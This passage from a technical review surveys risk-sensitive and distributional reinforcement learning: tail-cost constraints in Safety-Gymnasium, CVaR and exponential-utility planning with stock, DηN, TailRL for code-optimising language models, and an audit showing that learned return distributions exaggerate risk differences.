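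The remedy, ORAC, trains several cost critics and two reward critics. While gathering experience, the agent uses the disagreement among critics to estimate which actions might earn a high reward at a low cost, and shifts its actions towards those. This raised the success rates to 100% and 80%.

### The worst tenth of episodes on standard tasks

Reports on these benchmarks usually give only the mean cost, but Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution directly. They trained five standard algorithms, all of which limit the mean cost, on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. They then ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy.

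The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on mean cost, so an ordinary report of the mean would have exposed them. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best agents.

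Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints on two of the tasks in 38 training runs. Some agents learned which states make a violation unavoidable, and some tracked their remaining budget. Others set the safety weight from the worst recent episodes, or learned 32 quantiles of the cost for each state and action. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130.

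### OQ-SAC and the Gaussian version on running robots

For their main tests, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into a method they call OQ-SAC. It has three cost critics with 16 quantiles each, and the policy's penalty is the average of the four highest quantiles. The agent uses ORAC-style exploration and trains its critics more often on costly transitions. The safety weight is fixed for each task instead of changing during training.

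The comparison between OQ-SAC and a Gaussian WCSAC used four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. A method counts as safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is at most 25 in every training run.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | Gaussian return | Gaussian worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
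| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |

The Gaussian version was safe in two tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, but in Ant it did not learn to run. OQ-SAC was safe in every task except Walker2d, where one of its five training runs slightly exceeded the limit, at 28.3.

The two agents differed in their safety weights as well as their estimates, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using quantiles instead of a Gaussian. The Gaussian agent had a fixed safety weight of 5 in every task, while OQ-SAC had weights of 20 to 30 chosen for each task. In Hopper, OQ-SAC therefore penalized the same estimated cost six times as heavily. The original WCSAC, unlike this Gaussian agent, raises its weight whenever its estimated CVaR is over budget.

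Other results suggest that OQ-SAC's safety did not come from its tail estimate. Tetteh and Fleming trained a variant whose penalty was the average of all 16 quantiles, an estimate of the mean cost. It was safe in every run on the two tasks they tried, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Hopper, it also had a higher return than the full method, 1,246 compared with 877. An ordinary Lagrangian agent became safe on the same tasks when they lowered its target for the mean cost to 10 or 5, though they ran each setting only once.

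Because costs in these tasks cannot be negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean. Any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less therefore meets a limit of 25 on that average. A robot can keep its mean cost this low by running slightly below the speed limit. OQ-SAC's average costs in the four tasks were 0, 0.9, 2.4 and 0.1.

### Navigation among many hazards

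No such easy solution appeared in navigation, where Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC and two Lagrangian methods on four tasks with many hazards. None of the methods was safe on any task. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 76 to 475, and no method had a mean return above 8. They did not test the Gaussian version on these tasks.

They argue that an agent can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and successful are common. In 200 test episodes for each policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and earned high returns in both. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return.

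This describes a pattern but doesn't establish its cause, because all of the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks had a safe policy. The amount of training may also matter, since these agents trained for one million steps, while the quantile WCSAC that met its limit in PointGoal and CarButton trained for 4.5 million. That limit was also looser, because it covered the worst half of episodes instead of the worst tenth.

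To separate the effect of the number of hazards from that of the task type, Tetteh and Fleming trained one OQ-SAC agent each on PointGoal1 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, and none of the five agents was safe. With two hazards, the agent stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the worst ten had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over budget must therefore have had an average cost of at least 177, about seven times the budget.

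## Choosing actions for the tail of the total return

An agent with an exact return distribution can still handle risk badly, because the distribution usually covers only future reward. The best action often depends on the reward already collected as well.

### A target of six points

Suppose a fair coin flip sets the first reward to 0 or 4. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed reward of 2 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 6. It needs a total return of at least 6.

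The agent should gamble after a 0, because the certain 2 is not enough, and take the certain 2 after a 4, when it is enough. This plan succeeds in half of the runs that start with a 0 and all of those that start with a 4, or 75% overall.

An agent that cannot see the first reward succeeds 50% of the time whatever it does. If it always plays safe, it succeeds only after a 4, and if it always gambles, it succeeds only when it wins the gamble. Choosing between the two at random also gives 50%. Knowing the exact distribution of each option doesn't help the agent, because these distributions are the same after a 0 as after a 4.

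| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | Chance of at least 6 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 2 or 6 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Always gamble | 0, 4, 6 or 10 | 5 | 50% | 2 |
| Gamble after 0, play safe after 4 | 0 (25%) or 6 (75%) | 4.5 | 75% | 3 |
| Play safe after 0, gamble after 4 | 2 (50%), 4 (25%) or 10 (25%) | 4.5 | 25% | 2 |

The third plan also has the best CVaR at α = 0.5. An agent that picks each action by the CVaR of its remaining return, as IQN did in one experiment, would not find this plan. The remaining return has a CVaR of 2 for the certain reward and 0 for the gamble, so the agent would always choose the certain reward. Kastner and colleagues note that a general risk measure may have no optimal policy among those that depend only on the current state.

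### Objectives that ordinary planning can optimise

Marthe and colleagues asked which objectives ordinary backward planning optimises exactly. They let the planner store exact return distributions, so approximation errors could not cause a failure.

They prove that, in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, the only continuous objectives that work are the mean, exponential utilities, and any objective that ranks distributions in the same order as one of these. An objective is continuous if a small change in the distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, changes the objective only slightly.

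The proof rests on two properties that the objective must have:

- *Independence.* If one distribution is better than another, it must not become worse when chance mixes both with the same third distribution. The planner needs this because it chooses the action at one state without considering what happens at the others.
- *Translation.* If one distribution is better than another, it must not become worse when the same amount is added to every outcome. The planner needs this because it ignores past reward.

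CVaR does not satisfy independence. At α = 0.5, a certain 2 has a CVaR of 2, and an even gamble on 0 or 6 has a CVaR of 0. If each option is replaced by a certain 6 with probability 0.5, the first still has a CVaR of 2 but the second rises to 3, so the ranking reverses. The probability of reaching at least 6 does not satisfy translation. It is 0 for the certain 2 and 0.5 for the gamble, but after 4 is added to every outcome, it is 1 for the certain option and still 0.5 for the gamble.

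For continuous objectives, independence leaves only averages of some function f of the total, by a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Translation then determines the shape of f. Let φ(h) be the certain amount that is worth as much as a fair gamble on 0 or h. If past reward x does not affect the choice, then

f(x + φ(h)) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h)

Differentiating this twice with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). The ratio of f″ to f′, which economists use to measure risk aversion, is therefore the same at every x. Only straight lines and exponentials have this property.

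Quantiles are not continuous in this sense, so the theorem does not cover them, but ordinary planning cannot optimise them either because they lack independence. Learning the whole distribution therefore does not expand the set of continuous objectives that ordinary planning can optimise. Marthe and colleagues suggest that agents that choose actions by CVaR may still earn higher average scores because they explore differently.

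### Exponential utility

The exponential utility of a return is (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)], and a risk-averse agent uses a negative λ. For small λ, it expands to

mean + (λ/2) × variance + (λ²/6) × third central moment + …

The third central moment, which is the skewness before division by the cube of the standard deviation, is +0.75 for gamble A and −0.75 for gamble B, so exponential utility distinguishes them. At λ = −1:

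| Gamble | Mean and variance terms | With the third term | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| B | 1.125 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

For a Gaussian the series stops after the variance term. (Marthe and colleagues print the Gaussian formula without the factor ½.)

The terms after the variance are not always small. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of their sum cannot exceed λ²/48 times the cube of the range of possible returns. At λ = −1, the limit is 0.17 for A and B, whose outcomes span 2 points, and the actual sizes are 0.12 and 0.08. For returns that span 100 points, the limit is over 20,000, so exponential utility may behave very differently from a variance penalty.

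Backward planning for exponential utility needs only one number per state and action. With U for the exponential utility of the next reward, that number is

Q(s, a) = U(R) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λ max Q(S′, a′))]

Howard and Matheson published this approach in 1972, and Borkar later developed a version that learns from experience.

In the six-point example, the agent plays safe when λ is below about −0.24 and gambles when λ is closer to zero. Either way, it makes the same choice after a 0 as after a 4, and no value of λ produces the plan that succeeds 75% of the time.

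Discounting shrinks later gambles, so to optimise the exponential utility of the total return, the planner has to use a risk parameter of λγᵗ at step t. The best action may therefore depend on the time as well as the state.

### Stock and the threshold form of CVaR

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed how to optimise CVaR by adding a record of past reward to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this record the *stock*, and note that Kreps had outlined a similar quantity for undiscounted tasks in 1977. After each reward,

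new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the units of the next reward. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent is 1 point short of a target, so its stock is −1. If it earns nothing on this step, its stock becomes −2, because a reward one step later counts half as much, so the agent now needs 2 points.

Stock alone does not make CVaR suitable for backward planning, since CVaR still lacks independence. Bäuerle and Ott therefore used a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev had published in 2000:

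CVaR at level α = maximum over b of { b − E[(b − Z)₊] / α }

Here (b − Z)₊ is the shortfall of the return below the threshold b, or 0 if there is none. Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the average shortfall by that amount times the probability that the return falls below b. Raising b increases the whole expression until this probability reaches α, so the best b is the α-quantile.

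In the earlier list of ten returns, the 20% quantile is 3. Only the return of −10 falls below it, by 13 points, so the average shortfall over all ten returns is 1.3. The formula gives 3 − 1.3/0.2 = −3.5, the same CVaR as before.

For a fixed b, minimising the average shortfall is an ordinary planning problem, as long as the agent knows how far its return so far is from b. The agent tracks this distance as a stock that starts at −b. If the stock is negative at the end, its size is the shortfall, apart from the scaling by γ.

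With b = 6 in the six-point example, the agent starts with a stock of −6. After a 0, it still needs 6 points. The certain 2 would leave it 4 short and the gamble would leave it 3 short on average, so it gambles. After a 4, its stock is −2, and the certain 2 removes the shortfall. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds at α = 0.5.

| Threshold b | Best action after 0 | Best action after 4 | Average shortfall | b − shortfall / 0.5 |
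|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe | either | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | either | either | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | gamble | safe | 1.5 | 3 |
| 8 | gamble | either | 3.5 | 1 |
| 10 | gamble | gamble | 5 | 0 |

The maximum is 3, at b = 6, so the threshold method finds the best plan.

A search that improves b only in small steps can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. For a single policy, the formula has one peak or plateau as b varies, but the best policy changes with b, which can create several peaks. At α = 0.4, the example has a peak of 2 at b = 2 and a higher one of 2.25 at b = 6. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore try a grid of thresholds, but they leave open how wide it should be. A small α requires more accurate planning, because the formula divides any error in the average shortfall by α.

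Planning with stock takes more computation because the agent needs a good action for every combination of state and stock. Marthe and colleagues add that these algorithms need much more computation in practice than ordinary planning.

### Distributional dynamic programming

Bäuerle and Ott's planner stores an average shortfall for every state and stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues store a return distribution instead, which lets them use other objectives. Their planner starts from any guess and repeats these steps for every state and stock:

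1. It combines the possible rewards with the stored distributions at the next states and stocks, which gives a return distribution for each action.
2. It adds the current stock to every return and scores the result with the objective.
3. It stores the distribution of the action with the highest score.

The procedure works because the current stock plus the return still to come always equals (initial stock + whole return) / γᵗ. The planner can therefore evaluate the whole run from any point in it. In a task with n steps, n rounds are enough. In a discounted task without a step limit, the loss relative to the best policy shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ after n rounds.

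The objective has to meet these conditions:

- *Mixtures.* If one set of distributions is at least as good as another at every state and stock, it must remain so when chance picks the state and stock.
- *Scaling.* Multiplying two distributions by γ must not reverse their order.
- *Smoothness*, for discounted tasks without a step limit. The score may change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance.

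The condition on mixtures resembles the independence property of Marthe and colleagues. The translation property is no longer needed, because the stock already contains the past reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the planner can fail if either of the first two conditions is missing, but they do not know whether smoothness is necessary.

| Objective | Fixed number of steps, no discounting | Fixed number of steps, discounting | No step limit, discounting |
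|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, CVaR (through b) or average distance from a target | works | works | works |
| Chance of exceeding a target, or average squared distance from it | works | works | no guarantee |
| Exponential utility | works | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Maximizing the chance of exceeding a target can fail when there is no step limit. Suppose the target is any total above 0, and at each step the agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting one step doesn't lower the chance of success, because the agent can still take the reward later. The planner may therefore rate waiting as highly as finishing at every step, and the resulting policy may wait forever and earn nothing.

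### What the distribution adds to planning with stock

For most of these objectives, an agent with stock does not need a return distribution. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that if the objective is the average of a function f of the final stock, the designer can use an ordinary planner with a modified reward, much as they can with the adjusted running total described earlier. For CVaR, f(x) is x when x is negative and 0 otherwise.

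Objectives that are not averages require the full return distribution. For example, an objective might score a policy 1 if its total return is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A policy with a 1% chance of a loss then scores 0, the same as a policy that is certain to lose. An average would place the policy with the 1% chance between one that never loses and one that always does, so no modified reward can express this objective. The distributional planner can optimise it in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps.

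Ávila Pires and colleagues know of no objective that only the distributional planner can optimise in discounted tasks without a step limit. They prove that any objective meeting the mixture and smoothness conditions is an average of some function. CVaR itself is smooth but fails the mixture condition, so it has to be optimised through the threshold b.

A stored distribution also has a practical use, because the designer can evaluate a finished policy under several objectives without training it again.

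### DηN in small grids

DηN is a version of QR-DQN whose network also receives the stock. The agent adds the stock to each estimated quantile of the return, applies f to each sum, and picks the action with the highest average result. It uses the same rule to pick the next action when it computes its learning targets.

Ávila Pires and colleagues first tested DηN on 4 × 4 grids. In the CVaR test, one corner gave a reward of 1 and ended the run. Another gave a reward of 3, but to reach it the agent had to cross a cell that took away 2 points half the time. At small α the trained agent mostly went to the safe corner, and it chose the risky one more often as α rose. The same network worked for every α because only the starting stock changed.

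The test shows that the starting stock can control the agent's behaviour, but it is a weak test of safety. The risky route yields about 3 or about 1, and with γ = 0.997 even the bad outcome is less than 0.01 worse than the safe corner.

DηN also sometimes earned nothing, which was a mistake at every α. If errors in the learned distribution lead to a threshold that looks easy to reach, the agent may estimate a shortfall of zero for every action and choose at random. Its negative stock then becomes more negative at each step because it is divided by γ, until no possible reward can make up the shortfall.

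In another test, the agent had to finish quickly, with a penalty of 50 for each point by which its total fell below a limit. When the limit was −6, it could safely take a direct route of three steps, but it averaged 4.9 steps. With a penalty of 500, it averaged 6.5. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the larger penalty magnified small errors in the estimated shortfall and made the agent too cautious.

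### DηN in Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained 12 agents to reach a chosen score in the Atari game Pong instead of the highest one. The score was the discounted sum of points won minus points lost, and f was the negative of its absolute distance from the target. They tested each agent with several starting stocks.

| Target | Average score | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
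| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agents came close to every target in the table except the target of 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues think the training data contained too few games with such a high score.

They could not reproduce these results without *stock editing*. The movement of the ball does not depend on the stock, so a recorded transition is valid for any stock. Before each update, they replaced the starting stock of every recorded sequence with a random one and recalculated the later stocks. The agent could then learn about many targets from the same game.

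They also cut each game to 25 seconds. The agent acts 15 times per second and γ is 0.997, so a point won after 25 seconds adds 0.32 to the discounted score, and one won after a minute adds 0.07. Late in a full game, the agent's actions could hardly have changed that score.

The Pong results show that stock works with a large network and screen images, but not that it can control a bad tail, because the objective was to hit a target and the researchers had turned off the random action repeats that usually make the game unpredictable.

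### Caution at every step

Jonnalagadda and colleagues propose an agent that needs neither stock nor a return distribution. It uses a *nested* criterion, which applies exponential utility to the value of the next state at every step:

value(s) = reward + γ × (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × value(S′))]

Without discounting, the nested criterion is equivalent to the exponential utility of the total return. With discounting, the two differ because the nested criterion uses the same λ at every step, while the utility of the total return requires λγᵗ at step t.

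Suppose λ = −1, γ = 0.9, and the agent must choose between a certain reward of 3 and an equal chance of 0 or 10, with either reward arriving after 20 steps. Discounting multiplies all the rewards by about 0.12.

| Criterion | Certain 3 | Gamble on 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility of the total | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Nested criterion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The gamble is now so small that, judged by the total return, its higher mean outweighs the risk. The nested criterion applies the same risk aversion as it would to an immediate gamble and ranks the certain 3 higher.

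Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the nested criterion's Bellman update is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a unique solution, and the best policy depends only on the state. They also prove that the difference between the nested criterion and the exponential utility of the total shrinks in proportion to λ as λ approaches zero. But the policy the nested criterion selects may differ from the one that protects against the worst totals.

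Their learning algorithm adds a second difference. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate from single transitions, so the critic replaces it with a simpler expression that uses a learned model of the next state. They show that once this model is accurate, the critic, which stores λ times the value, does ordinary temporal-difference learning with the reward λr − γH, where H is the entropy of the next state, a measure of its unpredictability.

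Dividing by λ to return to the original units gives r − γH/λ. When λ is negative, the second term is a bonus for unpredictability. If a fair coin picks the next state, H is 0.69, so at λ = −0.01 the bonus is about 69γ points. The exact nested criterion never gives a risk-averse agent such a bonus, because it values an uncertain next state at no more than its mean.

This makes the experiments hard to interpret. In a grid world beside a cliff, the agent with λ = −0.01 stayed farthest from the edge and averaged 17.0 steps per path, while the agent with λ = 0.01 took 15.0 steps every time. A bonus for unpredictability could also have made the first agent's paths longer and more varied.

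In a stock-market test covering 2021 to 2023, the selected risk-averse agent earned 22%, and its largest fall from an earlier peak was 23.1%. An agent that learned a return distribution and chose actions by CVaR earned 47%, and its largest fall was 19.1%. Jonnalagadda and colleagues present their method as simpler and easier to adjust, not as better performing.

### Weighting updates by tail probabilities

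A policy gradient method can optimise an objective without backward planning, because it can score complete runs and does not have to divide the objective into steps. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate text, code or other complete answers. Its method, TailRL, has no critic, does not learn a return distribution, and concentrates on the best outcomes instead of the worst.

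Let p(τ) be the probability that an answer's reward exceeds a threshold τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean reward is the average of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL maximises the average of log p(τ) instead. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so a small increase in p(τ) counts 50 times as much when p(τ) is 1% as when it is 50%.

The agent estimates these weights from a group of answers to the same question. At each threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed it, and each answer's weight is its total credit over all thresholds. For four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the weights are 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.62. The best answer gets about 12 times the weight of the worst, compared with 5 times if the agent used the rewards as weights. The agent then subtracts the group's average weight from each answer's weight to reduce noise.

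Group size changes the objective as well as the noise. With one answer per group, before that subtraction, the method maximises the mean, and larger groups put more emphasis on rare high rewards.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed relative to the original for a correct one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that maximise the mean reward, learned to copy. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. When the researchers drew 1,024 programs for each test problem and kept the fastest correct one, TailRL's average speedup was 7.7 times, while the other methods produced no speedup.

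TailRL found a policy with a higher mean return than methods that aim for a high mean, because it kept exploring rare successes. The failures do little harm here, since a user can test the programs and discard the bad ones.

The same objective would be a poor choice for avoiding disasters. With rewards from 0 to 3, it ranks gamble A above gamble B only because A can reach 3 and B cannot. A gamble that pays 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise would also rank above B, despite having half of B's mean and three times its chance of a 0. At a low threshold that the policy already clears 99% of the time, the weight is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so preventing the remaining 1% of failures gets almost no more emphasis than in ordinary training.

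## Checking learned return distributions against real outcomes

An agent that chooses actions based on the tail of the return distribution relies on the differences in risk its network has learned between actions. In a simulator, researchers can check these differences by saving the game, trying each action thousands of times from that point and recording the returns. Prasad (2026) did this for QR-DQN, C51 and IQN in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* and found that most of the largest predicted differences were false.

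### The excess Wasserstein gap

Prasad looked for states where the network predicts that neither of the two best actions dominates the other, so that a cautious agent might not want the one with the higher mean. The measure compares the return distributions Z₁ and Z₂ of the two actions with the highest estimated means:

excess gap = W(Z₁, Z₂) − |E[Z₁] − E[Z₂]|

The Wasserstein distance W averages the sizes of the gaps between the two sets of quantiles, and the difference in means averages the same gaps with their signs. Let P be the average amount by which Z₁'s quantiles exceed Z₂'s, counting 0 where they do not, and let N be the average amount by which they fall short. Then W = P + N, the difference in means is P − N, and

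excess gap = P + N − |P − N| = 2 × the smaller of P and N

If one action dominates, all its quantiles are at least as high as the other's, so P or N is 0 and the excess gap is 0. If neither dominates, P and N are both positive, and so is the gap.

The quantiles of gamble A are 1 higher than those of gamble B in the lowest quarter of levels, 1 lower in the middle half and 1 higher in the top quarter. P and N are both 0.5, so the excess gap is 1. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs of A raises P to 0.75 and lowers N to 0.25, which halves the excess gap. Adding 1 instead makes N zero, because A then dominates B.

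When the excess gap is 0, CVaR and every other measure that respects dominance never rank the action with the higher mean below the other. A positive gap means only that some of these measures may disagree with the mean. The gap also misses errors that the two actions share. For example, it is 0 if the network wrongly predicts the same wide spread for both.

### Two thousand replays for each action

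The main tests used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. Prasad trained 15 QR-DQN agents, nine C51 agents and nine IQN agents on its versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. The games involve chance, since objects appear at random and the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action.

For each agent, the audit took these steps:

1. It collected 2,000 different states from the agent's own play and ranked them by predicted excess gap.
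2. It chose 49 of them, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking. Two bands covered the top 2%.
3. It restarted the game from saved copies of each state, forced one of the two actions and then let the agent play on, for up to 1,000 steps. It did this 2,000 times for each action.
4. It calculated the real excess gap from the recorded returns.

Prasad counted a trade-off as *confirmed* if the real gap was larger than chance would produce. The audit estimated the gap due to chance by splitting the returns of a single action into random halves 200 times and measuring the gap between the halves. A prediction counted as *refuted* if the predicted gap was larger than the real gap could plausibly be, given the variation in the 2,000 returns. Refutation therefore means that the network exaggerated the trade-off, which could still exist in a weaker form. Both tests corrected for checking many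 states at once.

Two earlier versions of the audit had given convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every replay from a saved copy had the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed the mistake because the outcomes were identical in a game where objects should appear at random, and fixed it by giving each copy a new random seed.

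The second version used only 200 replays per action and treated any gap above a small fixed threshold as real. An excess gap is never negative, so sampling errors cannot cancel out. In one Breakout state, two sets of 200 returns from the same distribution had an average gap of about 0.07, and the gap was above 0.22 one time in twenty. This version counted two thirds of the predicted trade-offs as confirmed, but all of those confirmations were due to sampling noise.

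### Results on three small games

| Agent | Game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, other states | Correlation of predicted and real gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
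| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

The audit refuted between 40% and 95% of the largest predicted gaps and confirmed no trade-off in any row. A small predicted gap is hard to refute, so the lower refutation rates further down the ranking do not mean that those predictions are better.

The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 replays of each action gave the same return, but the network predicted two wide distributions with an excess gap of up to 0.44. Prasad checked 70 states in QR-DQN's top 2% for Breakout, and 14 of them were of this kind.

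Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its states and repeated the tests. On average, the audit refuted 81% of the largest shuffled predictions, compared with 79% of the originals. Prasad concludes that the networks do no better than chance at choosing which states get their largest predicted gaps. However, if the real gaps are close to zero everywhere, shuffling would barely change the result, and there is almost no variation in them to correlate with the predictions. The results clearly show that the predicted gaps are too large, but they are weaker evidence about whether these agents could rank states by risk in a game with bigger differences between actions.

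The tests are also part of the reason there were no confirmations. With 200 random splits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201 under the usual formula. At Prasad's setting, the correction for multiple tests cannot confirm any of 245 states unless at least 13 reach that minimum. The published counts fit this explanation. When Prasad tested the 15 QR-DQN agents separately, with 49 states each, every agent had either no confirmations or three, the smallest nonzero number possible for 49 states. These games may therefore have a few real trade-offs.

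Prasad also checked one pretrained QR-DQN agent for each of two full-size Atari games. In Breakout, the 14 largest predicted gaps averaged 0.184, but the real gaps averaged zero, and the audit refuted all 14 predictions. In Seaquest, the 14 largest predicted gaps averaged only 0.021, and the audit refuted two. Both agents had trained without random action repeats, so the spread they learned could not come from randomness in the game. Prasad tried to train new agents with random repeats but left them out of the audit because they did not reach competitive scores with the available computing power.

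### A corridor with known risks

Prasad built a ten-step corridor to check that the audit can detect real trade-offs. At each step, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability, so both options have the same mean. The agent can see g at every step. If nothing later in the corridor were random, the excess gap would be exactly g.

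With g between 0 and 2, the audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and the other four states had g = 0. The correlation between predicted and real gaps was 0.92. Prasad then repeated the test with much smaller gambles:

| g | States | Confirmed | Average real gap | Average predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 100% | 0.082 | 0.018 |
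| 0.2 | 25 | 96% | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 100% | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The audit can therefore detect even small real trade-offs, and QR-DQN can learn to rank them. But QR-DQN underestimates their sizes, predicting gaps less than half as large as the real ones at every positive g. When g was 0, the audit refuted six of the ten predictions, although they were tiny.

The corridor is an easy case because the risk lies in the next reward, so the network can learn it directly from the rewards it observes. In Breakout, an action may change the risk of losing the ball many steps later, and the network has to learn this from its own estimates for the states in between. Prasad acknowledges that no test with known answers covers faint risks of this kind.

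### Following the agents' CVaR advice

Prasad next tested whether the learned distributions help an agent choose the safer action, using states from the top 2% in which the real CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed. The table shows how often each rule picked the action with the higher real CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Agent | Game | Picking by learned CVaR | Picking by learned mean |
|---|---|---|---|
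| QR-DQN | Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 36% | 57% |
| IQN | Breakout | 79% | 42% |
| IQN | Seaquest | 51% | 49% |
| IQN | Asterix | 47% | 73% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's learned CVaR was useful. Choosing actions by it gave a real CVaR that was on average 0.20 below the better action's, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the learned CVaR did worse than chance, picking the safer action only 24% of the time at α = 0.25. The average shortfall there was 0.65, compared with 0.30 when choosing by the mean. Prasad found no way to predict in which games the learned CVaR would be useful. The samples are small, with 27 states for QR-DQN in Breakout and 35 in Seaquest.

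This test probably measures more than judgement of risk. If one action's CVaR at α = 0.1 is higher by 1.36, the worst tenth of outcomes adds 0.136 to its advantage in the mean. For its overall mean to be lower, it would have to lose more than 0.136 at the other quantile levels, and the excess gap would be at least 0.27. The audit should usually detect a gap of that size, but it confirmed none. The safer action was therefore probably also better on average in most of these states, and the learned CVaR did well in Breakout because the learned means were poor.

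### Three attempted repairs

Prasad first trained QR-DQN agents to choose actions by CVaR at α = 0.25 instead of by the mean. This training did not make the agents' estimates of the tail more accurate. The audit refuted 88% to 98% of their largest predicted gaps and again confirmed none.

The second repair averaged the quantiles of five networks that learned from the same stored experience.

| Game | Ordinary QR-DQN | One network of the five | Average of all five |
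|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84% | 95% | 81% |
| Seaquest | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Asterix | 66% | 95% | 57% |

Averaging reduced the share of refuted predictions compared with a single network from the group, but the group's networks were individually worse than ordinary QR-DQN agents. The average was slightly better than those agents in two games and worse in Seaquest. Averaging also led to eight confirmed trade-offs in Breakout.

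The third repair was *recalibration*, which corrects the network's output without changing the network. Prasad used one group of states to find the best rule for converting predicted gaps into estimates of the real ones, then tested it on other states. The rule could not reverse the order of any two predictions. In the corridor with small gambles, it roughly doubled the predictions and still identified 98% of the real trade-offs. In the MinAtar games, it shrank the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size and identified no real trade-offs.

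Prasad concludes from this that the networks lack information about risk, rather than just having the wrong scale. The corridor result supports the method, but the MinAtar result does not establish this conclusion. If a game has almost no real trade-offs, a good correction should shrink every prediction towards zero, whether or not the network could detect a real trade-off.

### Where the false differences come from

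The three algorithms represent distributions differently, so Prasad suspects the cause is something they share. Each network learns from targets built from its own estimates while its policy keeps changing. Ranking thousands of states by predicted gap then makes the problem worse, because it puts the largest errors at the top.

To help narrow down the cause, Prasad trained the QR-DQN networks further on the recorded returns from some of the audited states. The average Wasserstein distance from the real distributions fell from 2.11 to 0.45 in those states and from 2.13 to 1.12 in others. The networks can therefore represent the real distributions much better than they do after ordinary training. But in the other states, the share of predictions that the audit refuted rose from 25% to 33%.

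With errors this large, false trade-offs are unsurprising. The predicted distribution for a single action was off by about 2, while the largest predicted gaps in Breakout averaged about 0.18. Even a slight difference between two actions' large errors can look like a trade-off.

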